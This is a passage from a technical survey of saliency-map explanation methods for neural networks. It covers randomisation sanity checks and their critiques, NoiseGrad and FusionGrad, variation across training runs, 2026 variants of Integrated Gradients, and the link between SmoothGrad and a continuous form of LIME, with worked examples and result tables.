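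The 2018 paper's cautionary example was an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that traces the outlines in a picture. It uses no network, yet its output looks much like the heatmaps of some explanation methods. Someone who expects the shape of a bird to matter could easily accept its outline as an explanation.

### How the test works

The experimenter computes an explanation of one image with the trained network, then replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computes the explanation again. The experimenter then randomises each lower layer in turn until no trained weights remain, measuring at each step how similar the new map is to the original. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, to see which layers each method depended on.

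They ran the test on Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 steps, and on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST and small pictures of clothes. Their accuracy on the digits was 99.2% and 98.7%. Random weights from two distributions gave the same results.

Four measures compared the maps:

- Rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' scores.
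- Rank correlation of the absolute scores, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Identical maps score 1 on each measure. To check that unrelated maps score about 0, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

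In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Its explanations should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

### Results for each method

Two of the methods were new to this comparison. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU unit, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map.

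| Method | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Gradient × input and IG | The outline of the object stayed visible, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random |
| Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM | The map did not change, however many layers were random |

SmoothGrad and plain gradient maps both changed substantially in the shuffled-label test. Guided Backpropagation did worst. In one example, its map for a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray looked virtually the same when all the weights were random, so a doctor could not have used it to check what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

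Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that it does, but its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often partly blank, and SSIM treats two blank patches as identical.

Most of the same researchers had reached a harsher conclusion in an earlier paper. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps on 200 images per dataset and found that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks. On Inception v3, the rank correlations for the gradient and IG fell at first, then held steady as the middle layers were randomised. The gradient changed most once randomisation approached the lowest layers.

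Their proposed reason was that a network's architecture produces useful low-level features even before training. In research they cite, a linear classifier reading the features of an untrained convolutional network had an error rate of only 2% on MNIST. If explanations mostly reflect such features, they will look similar whatever the upper layers have learned.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of IG, replied that the result depended on discarding the signs of the scores. IG passes the test when the signs are kept. The later paper reports both versions, so its conclusion about IG is mixed.

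### Why the outline survives in an IG map

Integrated Gradients (IG) multiplies the average gradient by the difference (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) between input and baseline. Randomising the weights changes only the average gradient. For a linear network f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ with a black baseline, the gradient map is wᵢ at each pixel and the IG map is wᵢxᵢ. If the weights are random, the gradient map is noise, but the IG map is a noisy copy of the photograph.

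The effect on the similarity scores can be large. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black and the rest white, as in a rough drawing of a digit, and two networks have unrelated random gradients. Both IG maps are zero at every black pixel and almost never zero at a white one, so the rank correlation of their absolute scores is about 0.98. If the scores keep their signs, the correlation is about 0, because the scores at white pixels are positive or negative at random. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying images by random numbers, and found that the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was blank.

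IG gives black pixels a score of zero because the chosen baseline is black, so the zeros are not an error in IG. But reading the visible outline as something the network learned is a mistake. Readers are more likely to make it with a heatmap of absolute scores than with one that colours positive and negative scores differently.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the multiplier's effect by leaving it out. On Inception, the maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of ordinary IG. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions, although the one without the multiplier does not satisfy completeness. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, contain the same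 multiplier.

The result was different for text. On BERT, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the median similarity between the IG explanations and the originals was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their attributions. Positive and negative attributions cancel in that sum, so little of the input's structure remains.

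The gradient of a convolutional network can also show outlines without any multiplier. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one layer, which applies the same small filter everywhere and adds up the ReLU outputs. For example, suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, and each unit computes ReLU(−a + 2b) for two neighbouring pixels a and b. Every unit is on except the one at the boundary, where −3 + 2 × 1 is negative. The gradients for the four middle pixels are 1, 2, −1 and 1. The gradient is the same in both uniform areas and differs only at the edge, even though the weights −1 and 2 are untrained.

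### Methods that need only outputs

Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. Two networks with the same output for every masked image get the same map, and if a network's outputs change, its map will generally change too. Unlike Guided Backpropagation, these methods therefore cannot be insensitive to the weights.

Gradient-free methods can still produce maps that look alike before and after the weights are randomised. In a linear network, occluding single pixels gives the same scores as IG, so the absolute rank correlation of 0.98 in the example applies to occlusion too. When LIME uses superpixels, their boundaries add to the similarity. They come from the photograph, so the outlines of objects remain in the map whatever the network does.

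Two groups tested variants of RISE. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to networks that locate and name objects, and found that random weights made the maps unintelligible. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) describes a similar check on S-RISE, a version for face recognition. The check was meant to address the concern that a method could look convincing just by highlighting the centre of every face. It used weights trained for unrelated vision tasks instead of random weights, and the maps became meaningless.

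RISE's formula predicts both results. If a randomised network gives nearly the same output for every masked image, the map is little more than the average of the masks, as it is when an object fills the whole picture. The tests confirm that the RISE variants respond to the network, but not that the maps for the trained network are accurate.

The test also takes a lot of computation for these methods. Randomising Inception v3 in 17 steps requires 17 new explanations per photograph. At 8,000 masks per explanation, RISE would need 136,000 forward passes, while saliency maps would need 17 forward and 17 backward passes.

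### When a map should stay the same

The test assumes that a good explanation changes when the weights do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether this holds depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks.

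They therefore designed tasks in which a correct explanation should look different for a trained network than for an untrained one. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps for a random network were visibly different.

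This shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2018 results. The method is still not safe to use on ordinary photographs, where its maps for trained and random networks can look alike and users have no designed task to reveal the difference. The outcome can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of explanation method. For example, a smoothed form of Guided Backpropagation failed on the Faster R-CNN detector.

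Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that when only the upper layers are randomised, the trained lower layers still determine which parts of the image reach them. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter, so a faithful explanation should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised everything above layer 12, the lake and grass in their photographs stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps.

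Strong signals also tend to stay strong as they pass through random layers. Suppose a random unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times as active as the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of outweighing it. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore probably dominate the output even when the layers above are random.

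Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because they contain skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The explanation barely changed, as it should when the network's behaviour is largely the same.

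These arguments weaken any ranking based on how quickly maps change in the early steps. They are less useful for defending Guided Backpropagation, because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, with no trained layers left to explain the similarity.

### Why noise scores well

Binder and colleagues' other objection concerns the similarity measures. For two matching patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

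(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and only C remains in the numerator. With variances of 0.05 and the common value C = 0.0009, the factor is below 0.01. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random map each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result in this test.

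Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so the plain gradient may have done well partly because its maps are erratic. SSIM alone cannot separate the effect of randomising the weights from noise that was already there. Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the fall in the output. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient and IG on this test, which reverses the order in the randomisation test.

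Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights affects an explanation at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. In their 2022 abstract, they called the test inadequate for ranking. In the 2023 version, they warn more mildly that people can overinterpret the test if they make it a primary criterion.

### The smoothed and efficient versions

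In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. To reduce noise in the maps, the smoothed version averages the explanations for 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, and compares the averages for the original and randomised networks. It also randomises layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers cannot preserve the map.

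Smoothing raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, which is a worse result in this test, and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Smoothing requires about 50 times as many explanations. It can also hide a real defect, because people who use the plain gradient see its noise.

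The efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes:

q = (ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before)

To compute ξ, the experimenter sorts the pixel scores into bins and calculates the entropy, −Σ pᵦ log pᵦ, where pᵦ is the share of pixels in bin b. A map with 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is about 3.3. The test needs only two explanations per image.

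Entropy ignores where the pixels are, so q can miss a change in what the map highlights. If a map highlighted a dog before randomisation and an equally large patch of sky afterwards, q would be 0. Entropy also has less room to rise if the map is already noisy. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the result can depend on the size of the object and the number of bins.

The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was consistently best across the networks and datasets. As a check, Hedström and colleagues included random maps, which should come last. The efficient version ranked these maps lower than the original test did, but in some settings it still ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP slightly below them.

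They then scored the reliability of all three tests from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results when the input or weights change slightly, and different results when the changes are disruptive. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and explanation methods, the efficient version scored highest in nine and the smoothed version in seven.

| Version of the test | Average reliability over the 16 combinations |
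|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 |
| Smoothed | 0.62 |
| Efficient | 0.65 |

The differences are small, and many are within the variation between repeated runs. The repairs help, but none of the three versions is reliable enough to rank methods with similar scores.

Every explanation method that Hedström and colleagues tested gave at least somewhat different output when the weights were randomised, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend. That version can still catch a method that behaves like an edge detector. But Tan (2023) points out in *The Generalizability of Explanations* that almost any output that depends on the model would pass, including many that explain nothing.

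## Noisy gradients and averaging over perturbed weights, 2021 to 2026

Fully randomising a network's weights erases what it has learned, but adding mild noise to them leaves most of it intact. Bykov and colleagues designed NoiseGrad to remove the speckle from gradient-based maps by averaging explanations over noisy copies of the network. SmoothGrad has the same aim but averages over noisy copies of the input. Whether averaging can remove the speckle depends on its source.

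### Why gradients are noisy

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where two pieces meet. Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. For example, the small network t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Stacking ten copies, each feeding the next, gives an output that stays between 0 and 1 but zigzags through 1,024 pieces, with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024. Moving x by a thousandth is usually enough to reverse the sign of the gradient.

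Trained networks are less extreme, but their gradients look more like white noise as the number of layers grows. David Balduzzi and colleagues named this gradient shattering in 2017. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, point out that ordinary training does nothing to prevent it, because the training objective does not constrain the gradients with respect to the input.

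Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the noise in terms of frequencies. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and differentiating it multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = sin x₁ + 0.01 sin 200x₂ at the input (0, 0). Changing x₁ can move the output by up to 1 in either direction, while changing x₂ can move it by only 0.01. But the slopes are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so a saliency map ranks x₂ above x₁.

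Averaging over noisy inputs has the opposite effect. Averaging a wave of frequency ω over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies its amplitude by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which hardly affects slow waves and almost eliminates fast ones. With σ = 0.02, the average slopes in the example are 1.00 for x₁ and 0.0007 for x₂, which reverses the ranking of the two features. This damping of fast waves is one explanation of why SmoothGrad works, and it means the noise level determines which frequencies count.

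Mehrpanah and colleagues extend the argument to a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, and conclude that its maps can contradict each other at different noise levels. Their maps for ResNet-50 change visibly with the noise. But the theory is less convincing for this version, because squared gradients cannot cancel each other out. In the example, the squared slopes average about 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the ripple still ranks first, whereas their formula predicts that noise would suppress it. Squaring improved SmoothGrad's deletion score on ImageNet from 0.179 to 0.157.

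Bykov and colleagues suspect instead that SmoothGrad works by collecting gradients at the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes and the output is steepest. The noise usually recommended for SmoothGrad is strong enough to lower a classifier's accuracy noticeably, so some of the noisy images must cross that boundary. If this is why SmoothGrad works, moving the boundary towards the image by changing the weights should work as well as moving the image towards the boundary by adding noise.

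### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

Let E(x; W) be any explanation of the input x for a network with weights W. NoiseGrad computes

NoiseGrad(x) = (1/M) × Σᵢ E(x; W·ηᵢ)

where ηᵢ holds a separate random factor for every weight, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. FusionGrad adds noise ξⱼ to the input as well:

FusionGrad(x) = [ 1 / (M × N) ] × Σᵢ Σⱼ E(x + ξⱼ; W·ηᵢ)

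To choose σ, Bykov and colleagues measure the relative fall in accuracy,

AD(σ) = 1 − [ A(σ) − A(∞) ] / [ A(0) − A(∞) ]

where A(σ) is the accuracy with noise σ, A(0) is the original accuracy and A(∞) is chance. They recommend the noise level at which AD is about 5%. A network that sorts images into ten equally common classes with 98.5% accuracy has a chance level of 10%, so the rule allows its accuracy to fall to 94.1%. For FusionGrad they suggest halving both noise levels. In their experiments they fixed the input noise at 10% of the pixel range and raised the weight noise until the joint fall was 5%.

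The NoiseGrad paper also gives the method a Bayesian interpretation. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, which expresses the uncertainty that remains after training. In this interpretation, NoiseGrad's noisy copies of the network are rough samples from a widened posterior. On a small regression problem, the noise gave uncertainty estimates similar to those of more careful approximations to the posterior, though less precise. But a true posterior is wider for weights that the training data constrain less, whereas NoiseGrad's noise depends only on a weight's size, so a weight of zero gets none.

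### The one-unit network with noise

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − wx) with w = 1 shows the effect of averaging over perturbed weights. At x = 1.1, the output has just reached its maximum of 1, so the gradient is 0.

NoiseGrad multiplies w by noise with σ = 0.2. The output is still on its slope when w is below 1/1.1 = 0.91, which happens in 32% of the copies. The gradient in those copies is w, which averages only 0.78 because they are the copies with small weights. NoiseGrad therefore gives 0.32 × 0.78, or about 0.25.

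If noise of the same size is added to x instead, the input falls below 1 in 31% of cases. The gradient there is exactly 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.31. FusionGrad with both noise levels halved gives about 0.23.

All three averages give the feature some importance, as the hypothesis about boundaries predicts. None is close to the 1 that IG gives with a baseline of 0, and all depend on x being near the kink. At x = 2, for example, NoiseGrad gives only 0.003.

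In a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the weights gives the plain gradient in expectation. The gradient for feature i in each copy is wᵢηᵢ, and the noise factor ηᵢ has mean 1, so the mean gradient is wᵢ. The same holds for stacked linear layers, because the product of independent factors with mean 1 also has mean 1. With 25 copies, the result is slightly worse than the plain gradient, since each score has a random error of about 4%. Any benefit of NoiseGrad must come from nonlinear units that respond differently in different copies.

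### Digits on random backgrounds

To test the methods, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels onto small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They chose the photographs at random, so the background held no information about the digit. A ResNet-9 network learned to name the digits, and the researchers compared absolute gradient maps for 256 test images using four measures:

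- Localisation is the share of the 256 highest-scoring pixels that lie in the box around the digit. A random map would score 0.25.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the total score of 32 random pixels and the fall in the output when those pixels turn black.
- Robustness is the largest change in the map under small changes to the image, so lower is better.
- Sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total score.

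| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Robustness (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Averaging of any kind clearly improves localisation, but it matters little whether the noise goes into the image or the weights. When Bykov and colleagues tuned the noise levels for localisation instead of setting them by their rules, the two kinds of noise worked about equally well, and combining them worked slightly better.

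The gains in faithfulness are small. FusionGrad improves on the plain gradient by 0.028, while the standard deviation across images is about 0.15. A paired statistical test can detect a difference of this size if it is consistent, but the difference would rarely matter to someone looking at a single map. The largest gain is in robustness, which is the least informative of the four criteria because a method that produced the same map for every image would score perfectly.

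The 5% rule also comes from digit images of this kind. Localisation improved with more noise until accuracy had fallen by about 5%, then got worse. This fits the idea that nearby boundaries help, but it also fits simple smoothing, since too little noise leaves the fluctuations in place and too much destroys what the network learned. The tuning does not obviously favour NoiseGrad, because SmoothGrad also used its best noise level.

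The benefit was smaller for IG, whose localisation score rose from 0.64 to 0.69 with NoiseGrad and 0.70 with FusionGrad. A smaller gain would be expected if the benefit comes from averaging, because IG already averages gradients along its path. On ImageNet photographs with plain gradients, NoiseGrad located objects no better than SmoothGrad (0.685 against 0.688), though FusionGrad reached 0.747.

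An explanation method can locate objects better than another but rank pixels worse. In tests by Myana and colleagues on ResNet-101, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped with the objects more than IG's (0.129 against 0.078, where 1 is a perfect match), but its insertion score was lower (0.183 against 0.395).

### The cost of noisy weights

Bykov and colleagues found that 25 to 50 noisy networks were enough for NoiseGrad, so a gradient map takes 25 to 50 forward passes and as many backward passes. FusionGrad needs about 10 networks and 10 noisy inputs, or about 100 passes of each kind. Applying NoiseGrad to Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes at least 1,250 of each.

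Counting passes understates the computation required, because every copy of the network also needs a random number for each weight. ResNet-18 has more than 11 million weights, over 70 times its number of input values. On a GPU, with 100 samples each, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad for gradient maps and twice as long for IG. On a CPU, the times were similar because computing the explanations took far longer than drawing the noise.

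Weight noise works with explanations that are not tied to a particular input. For example, researchers can synthesise an image that strongly activates one unit to see what the unit responds to. Bykov and colleagues did this for the average of several noisy networks and judged the images more vivid and easier to recognise.

### Networks from different training runs

Adding noise to one set of weights samples only nearby weights. Retraining the network from a different random start can produce weights much further away, as it did for the 50 networks trained on the Granada bus survey.

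Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this for image classifiers. They trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training images. All reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each image and explanation method, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the standard deviation across networks. A ratio below 1 means that the variation across networks is larger than the average map.

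| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.68 |
| IG | 0.70 |
| LIME | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 |

Only Grad-CAM's ratio was clearly above 1, perhaps partly because its maps are coarse. LIME's explanations also varied, even though LIME uses only the network's outputs, so shattered gradients cannot be the whole cause of the variation. Some of LIME's variation comes from its random masks. The networks had probably also learned to rely on somewhat different features. In smaller experiments on pictures of clothes, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra depth and nonlinear units lowered it.

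Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the saliency maps of many separately trained networks. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 improves it about 5.5 times. This works well for someone who wants to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, but training 30 networks takes far more computation than adding noise to one.

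Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, compared the two approaches on five financial datasets. They trained 1,000 small networks per dataset, differing only in their starting weights, and measured how far two models' five most important features agreed, including whether each counted for or against the outcome. The models were single networks, plain ensembles of four networks, or ensembles of four in which each network was also averaged over noisy copies of itself. These are the results for SmoothGrad:

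| Dataset | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Ensembles of four with weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| German credit | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Adult income | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Credit card default | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement came from combining separately trained networks. Weight noise added a little more without extra training, even though SmoothGrad had already averaged over noisy inputs, so the two kinds of noise are not interchangeable here. Weight noise in the first layer had the most effect.

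These figures measure agreement between models, not faithfulness. With strong noise, agreement sometimes kept rising while accuracy fell.

### Which network the average explains

The main objection to NoiseGrad is that it explains a family of networks, when the user wanted to understand one. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) proved in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that for signed gradients and IG, the average of the explanations is the explanation of the average output. With these methods, NoiseGrad correctly explains the mean output of the noisy copies rather than the output of the original network. The result does not cover absolute gradients, which the digit test used.

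In the one-unit example at x = 1.1, the mean output of the noisy copies is 0.95 and its slope is 0.25, whereas the actual network outputs 1 and has a slope of 0. The plain gradient therefore correctly describes how the actual network responds to a tiny change in x, and NoiseGrad does not. The same objection applies to SmoothGrad, which describes a blurred network.

One can reply that few people care about tiny changes, and that details which disappear when the weights shift slightly are probably accidents of training. This defence is reasonable for someone studying what networks of a given kind tend to learn, but weaker for a bank customer who wants to know why one particular network refused a loan. Under the 5% rule, some of the noisy copies may have approved the loan.

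The faithfulness scores in the digit test are the most relevant evidence because they compare the maps with the network's own outputs. These scores rose only slightly with averaging.

Averaging also hides disagreement among the maps. In the Bayesian study, the maps for one picture of trousers fell into seven clusters, each highlighting a different pattern. In a test on lung tissue, the plain average located cancer cells barely better than the ordinary explanation (0.664 against 0.653, where 0.5 is chance). Giving each pixel the 99th percentile of its scores across the sampled networks worked better, at 0.720. This method marks a pixel even if only a few of the networks rely on it, which suits a screening tool that must not miss a tumour.

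The objection no longer applies if the average also makes the predictions. Ley and colleagues predicted with the same ensemble they explained, which requires several forward passes per prediction.

### Changing IG instead of the weights

Three methods from 2026 reduce noise without changing the network. They adjust the path along which IG integrates gradients, or how much each gradient counts.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, changed the path. IG's straight line brings in the outline of a dog and the texture of its fur at the same rate. Spectral IG splits the difference between image and baseline into simple patterns by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method that also gives each pattern a strength sᵢ. The strongest pattern, with strength s₁, enters first. Pattern i starts to appear at the point

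aᵢ = (1 − ω) × (1 − sᵢ/s₁)

along the path and is complete at aᵢ + ω. With the recommended ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern enters between 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. Setting ω to 1 gives ordinary IG.

The scores still satisfy completeness, but a straight-line path also guarantees equal scores for features with the same role and values, and that guarantee is lost. If flipping the image or rotating it by a quarter turn doesn't change the classifier's output, the scores still flip or rotate with the image.

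On ImageNet with ResNet-18, Spectral IG raised the insertion score from IG's 0.256 to 0.380 and lowered the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.038, but took about 16% longer. On pet photographs, also with ResNet-18, a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image had a better combined score. On text, Spectral IG came close to IG's results only with a large ω, which makes the two methods almost the same. There is a good reason to start with coarse patterns in photographs, but words have no obvious equivalent.

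Entropy-regularised IG, the method of Myana and colleagues, keeps the straight line and changes the weighting. At each step it takes the change in the output and divides it among the features in the proportions

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ controls how evenly the credit is spread. The proportions add up to 1, so completeness holds. But a feature with a gradient of zero still gets a share. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 1) and the recommended τ = 3, the method gives x₁ a score of 0.58 and x₂ a score of 0.42, although the function ignores x₂. IG gives 1 and 0.

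On ResNet-101, the largest change in the method's maps under small changes to the image was 0.000086, compared with 0.010 for the best rival and 0.687 for IG. The even spreading may account for much of this stability, because a map that spreads the same total over all the pixels has tiny scores, so any change in them is tiny too. On a measure that allows for the size of the scores, the advantage over the best rival shrank from more than 100 times to about 12 times, and on one vision transformer it was only 1.4 times. Localisation also improved, with an overlap of 0.162 on ResNet-101 compared with 0.078 for IG. Insertion and deletion scores were about the same as those of IDGI, an earlier method that divides each change in the model's output in proportion to gᵢ² and gives ignored features nothing.

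SIGMA, which Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, does without a chosen baseline. It starts from the image, adds and subtracts a random pattern, and uses the two outputs to estimate a direction in which the network's confidence falls. It takes a small step that way and repeats until confidence is below 1%. The attribution adds up the gradients gₖ along the way, scaled by the fall in confidence at each step:

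SIGMA(x) = Σₖ gₖ × [ f(xₖ₋₁) − f(xₖ) ] / Σᵢ gₖ,ᵢ

Henry and colleagues average seven such paths. The scaling ensures completeness, but the formula as written divides by the sum of the gradients, which can be zero. For f = x₁ − x₂, for example, the gradients are 1 and −1.

The path ends at a noisy version of the image that a person can still recognise but the network cannot. This noisy image acts as a baseline, and it resembles the altered microscope picture that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against, because it still contains the object. SIGMA's scores therefore reflect what makes the network's confidence collapse, which may differ from what the object contributed.

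SIGMA scored higher than IG on three convolutional networks but lower on a vision transformer (0.75 against 0.76). On X-ray scans of baggage, SIGMA's highest-scoring pixel fell on the prohibited item in 58% of cases, compared with 23% for IG. On lung scans, SIGMA scored 58% on the same measure and IG scored 94%.

Each paper reports an insertion score or a close variant. The networks and procedures differ between papers, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

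| Method | Network | IG | New method | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral IG | ResNet-18 | 0.256 | 0.380 | 0.350 |
| Entropy-regularised IG | ResNet-101 | 0.395 | 0.489 | 0.492 |
| SIGMA | ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

All three methods score better than plain IG on this measure, but they score only slightly better than the best of the other IG variants, or no better at all. None of the three papers includes NoiseGrad in its main comparisons, so it is unclear whether changing the path reduces noise more effectively than averaging over weights.

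## When the methods agree, and what none can guarantee

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey). Noise accounts for some of this disagreement. Theoretical work, mostly from 2020 to 2024, suggests that the rest depends more on what the scores measure than on how the methods compute them. Two gradient methods can give very different scores, and a gradient method can give scores identical to those of a method that uses only outputs.

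### SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, their version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to features, as SmoothGrad does, instead of covering them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving every noisy copy equal weight and allowing any number of nonzero scores. They proved that, as the number of copies grows, C-LIME and the signed version of SmoothGrad converge to the same scores.

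For one feature, the proof is short. Let a = x + ε be a noisy input, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The best-fitting line through the points (a, f(a)) has the slope

cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

where the covariance, cov, measures how strongly the output tends to rise with a. SmoothGrad's score is the average derivative, E[f′(a)]. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the Gaussian density p, whose own derivative is −(a − x)p(a)/σ²:

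E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = ∫ f(a) × [(a − x)/σ²] × p(a) da = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma. With several features and independent noise, it holds for each feature separately.

In the one-unit network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), SmoothGrad gives 0.31 at x = 1.1 with σ = 0.2. A line fitted to the outputs for many noisy inputs would also have a slope of 0.31, and fitting it requires no backward pass. The gradient estimate that Zhang, Feng and colleagues used for GPT-Vision relies on the same covariance between input noise and output.

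However, the two methods need different numbers of copies. To keep the error below e, except with probability q, SmoothGrad needs at most about

(G/e)² × ln(d/q)

copies, times a constant, where G is the size of the largest gradient and d is the number of features. The bound for C-LIME has an extra factor of d. In both bounds, halving the error takes four times as many copies. Both methods needed far fewer copies in experiments than the bounds suggest, though SmoothGrad still converged faster. The bound for C-LIME also grows steeply as σ shrinks, yet less noise made both methods converge faster in practice, probably because most functions are nearly linear over a small region.

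The gap is largest for images. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values. A least-squares fit with a slope for each value and a constant needs at least 150,529 copies to have a unique answer, while SmoothGrad typically uses 50.

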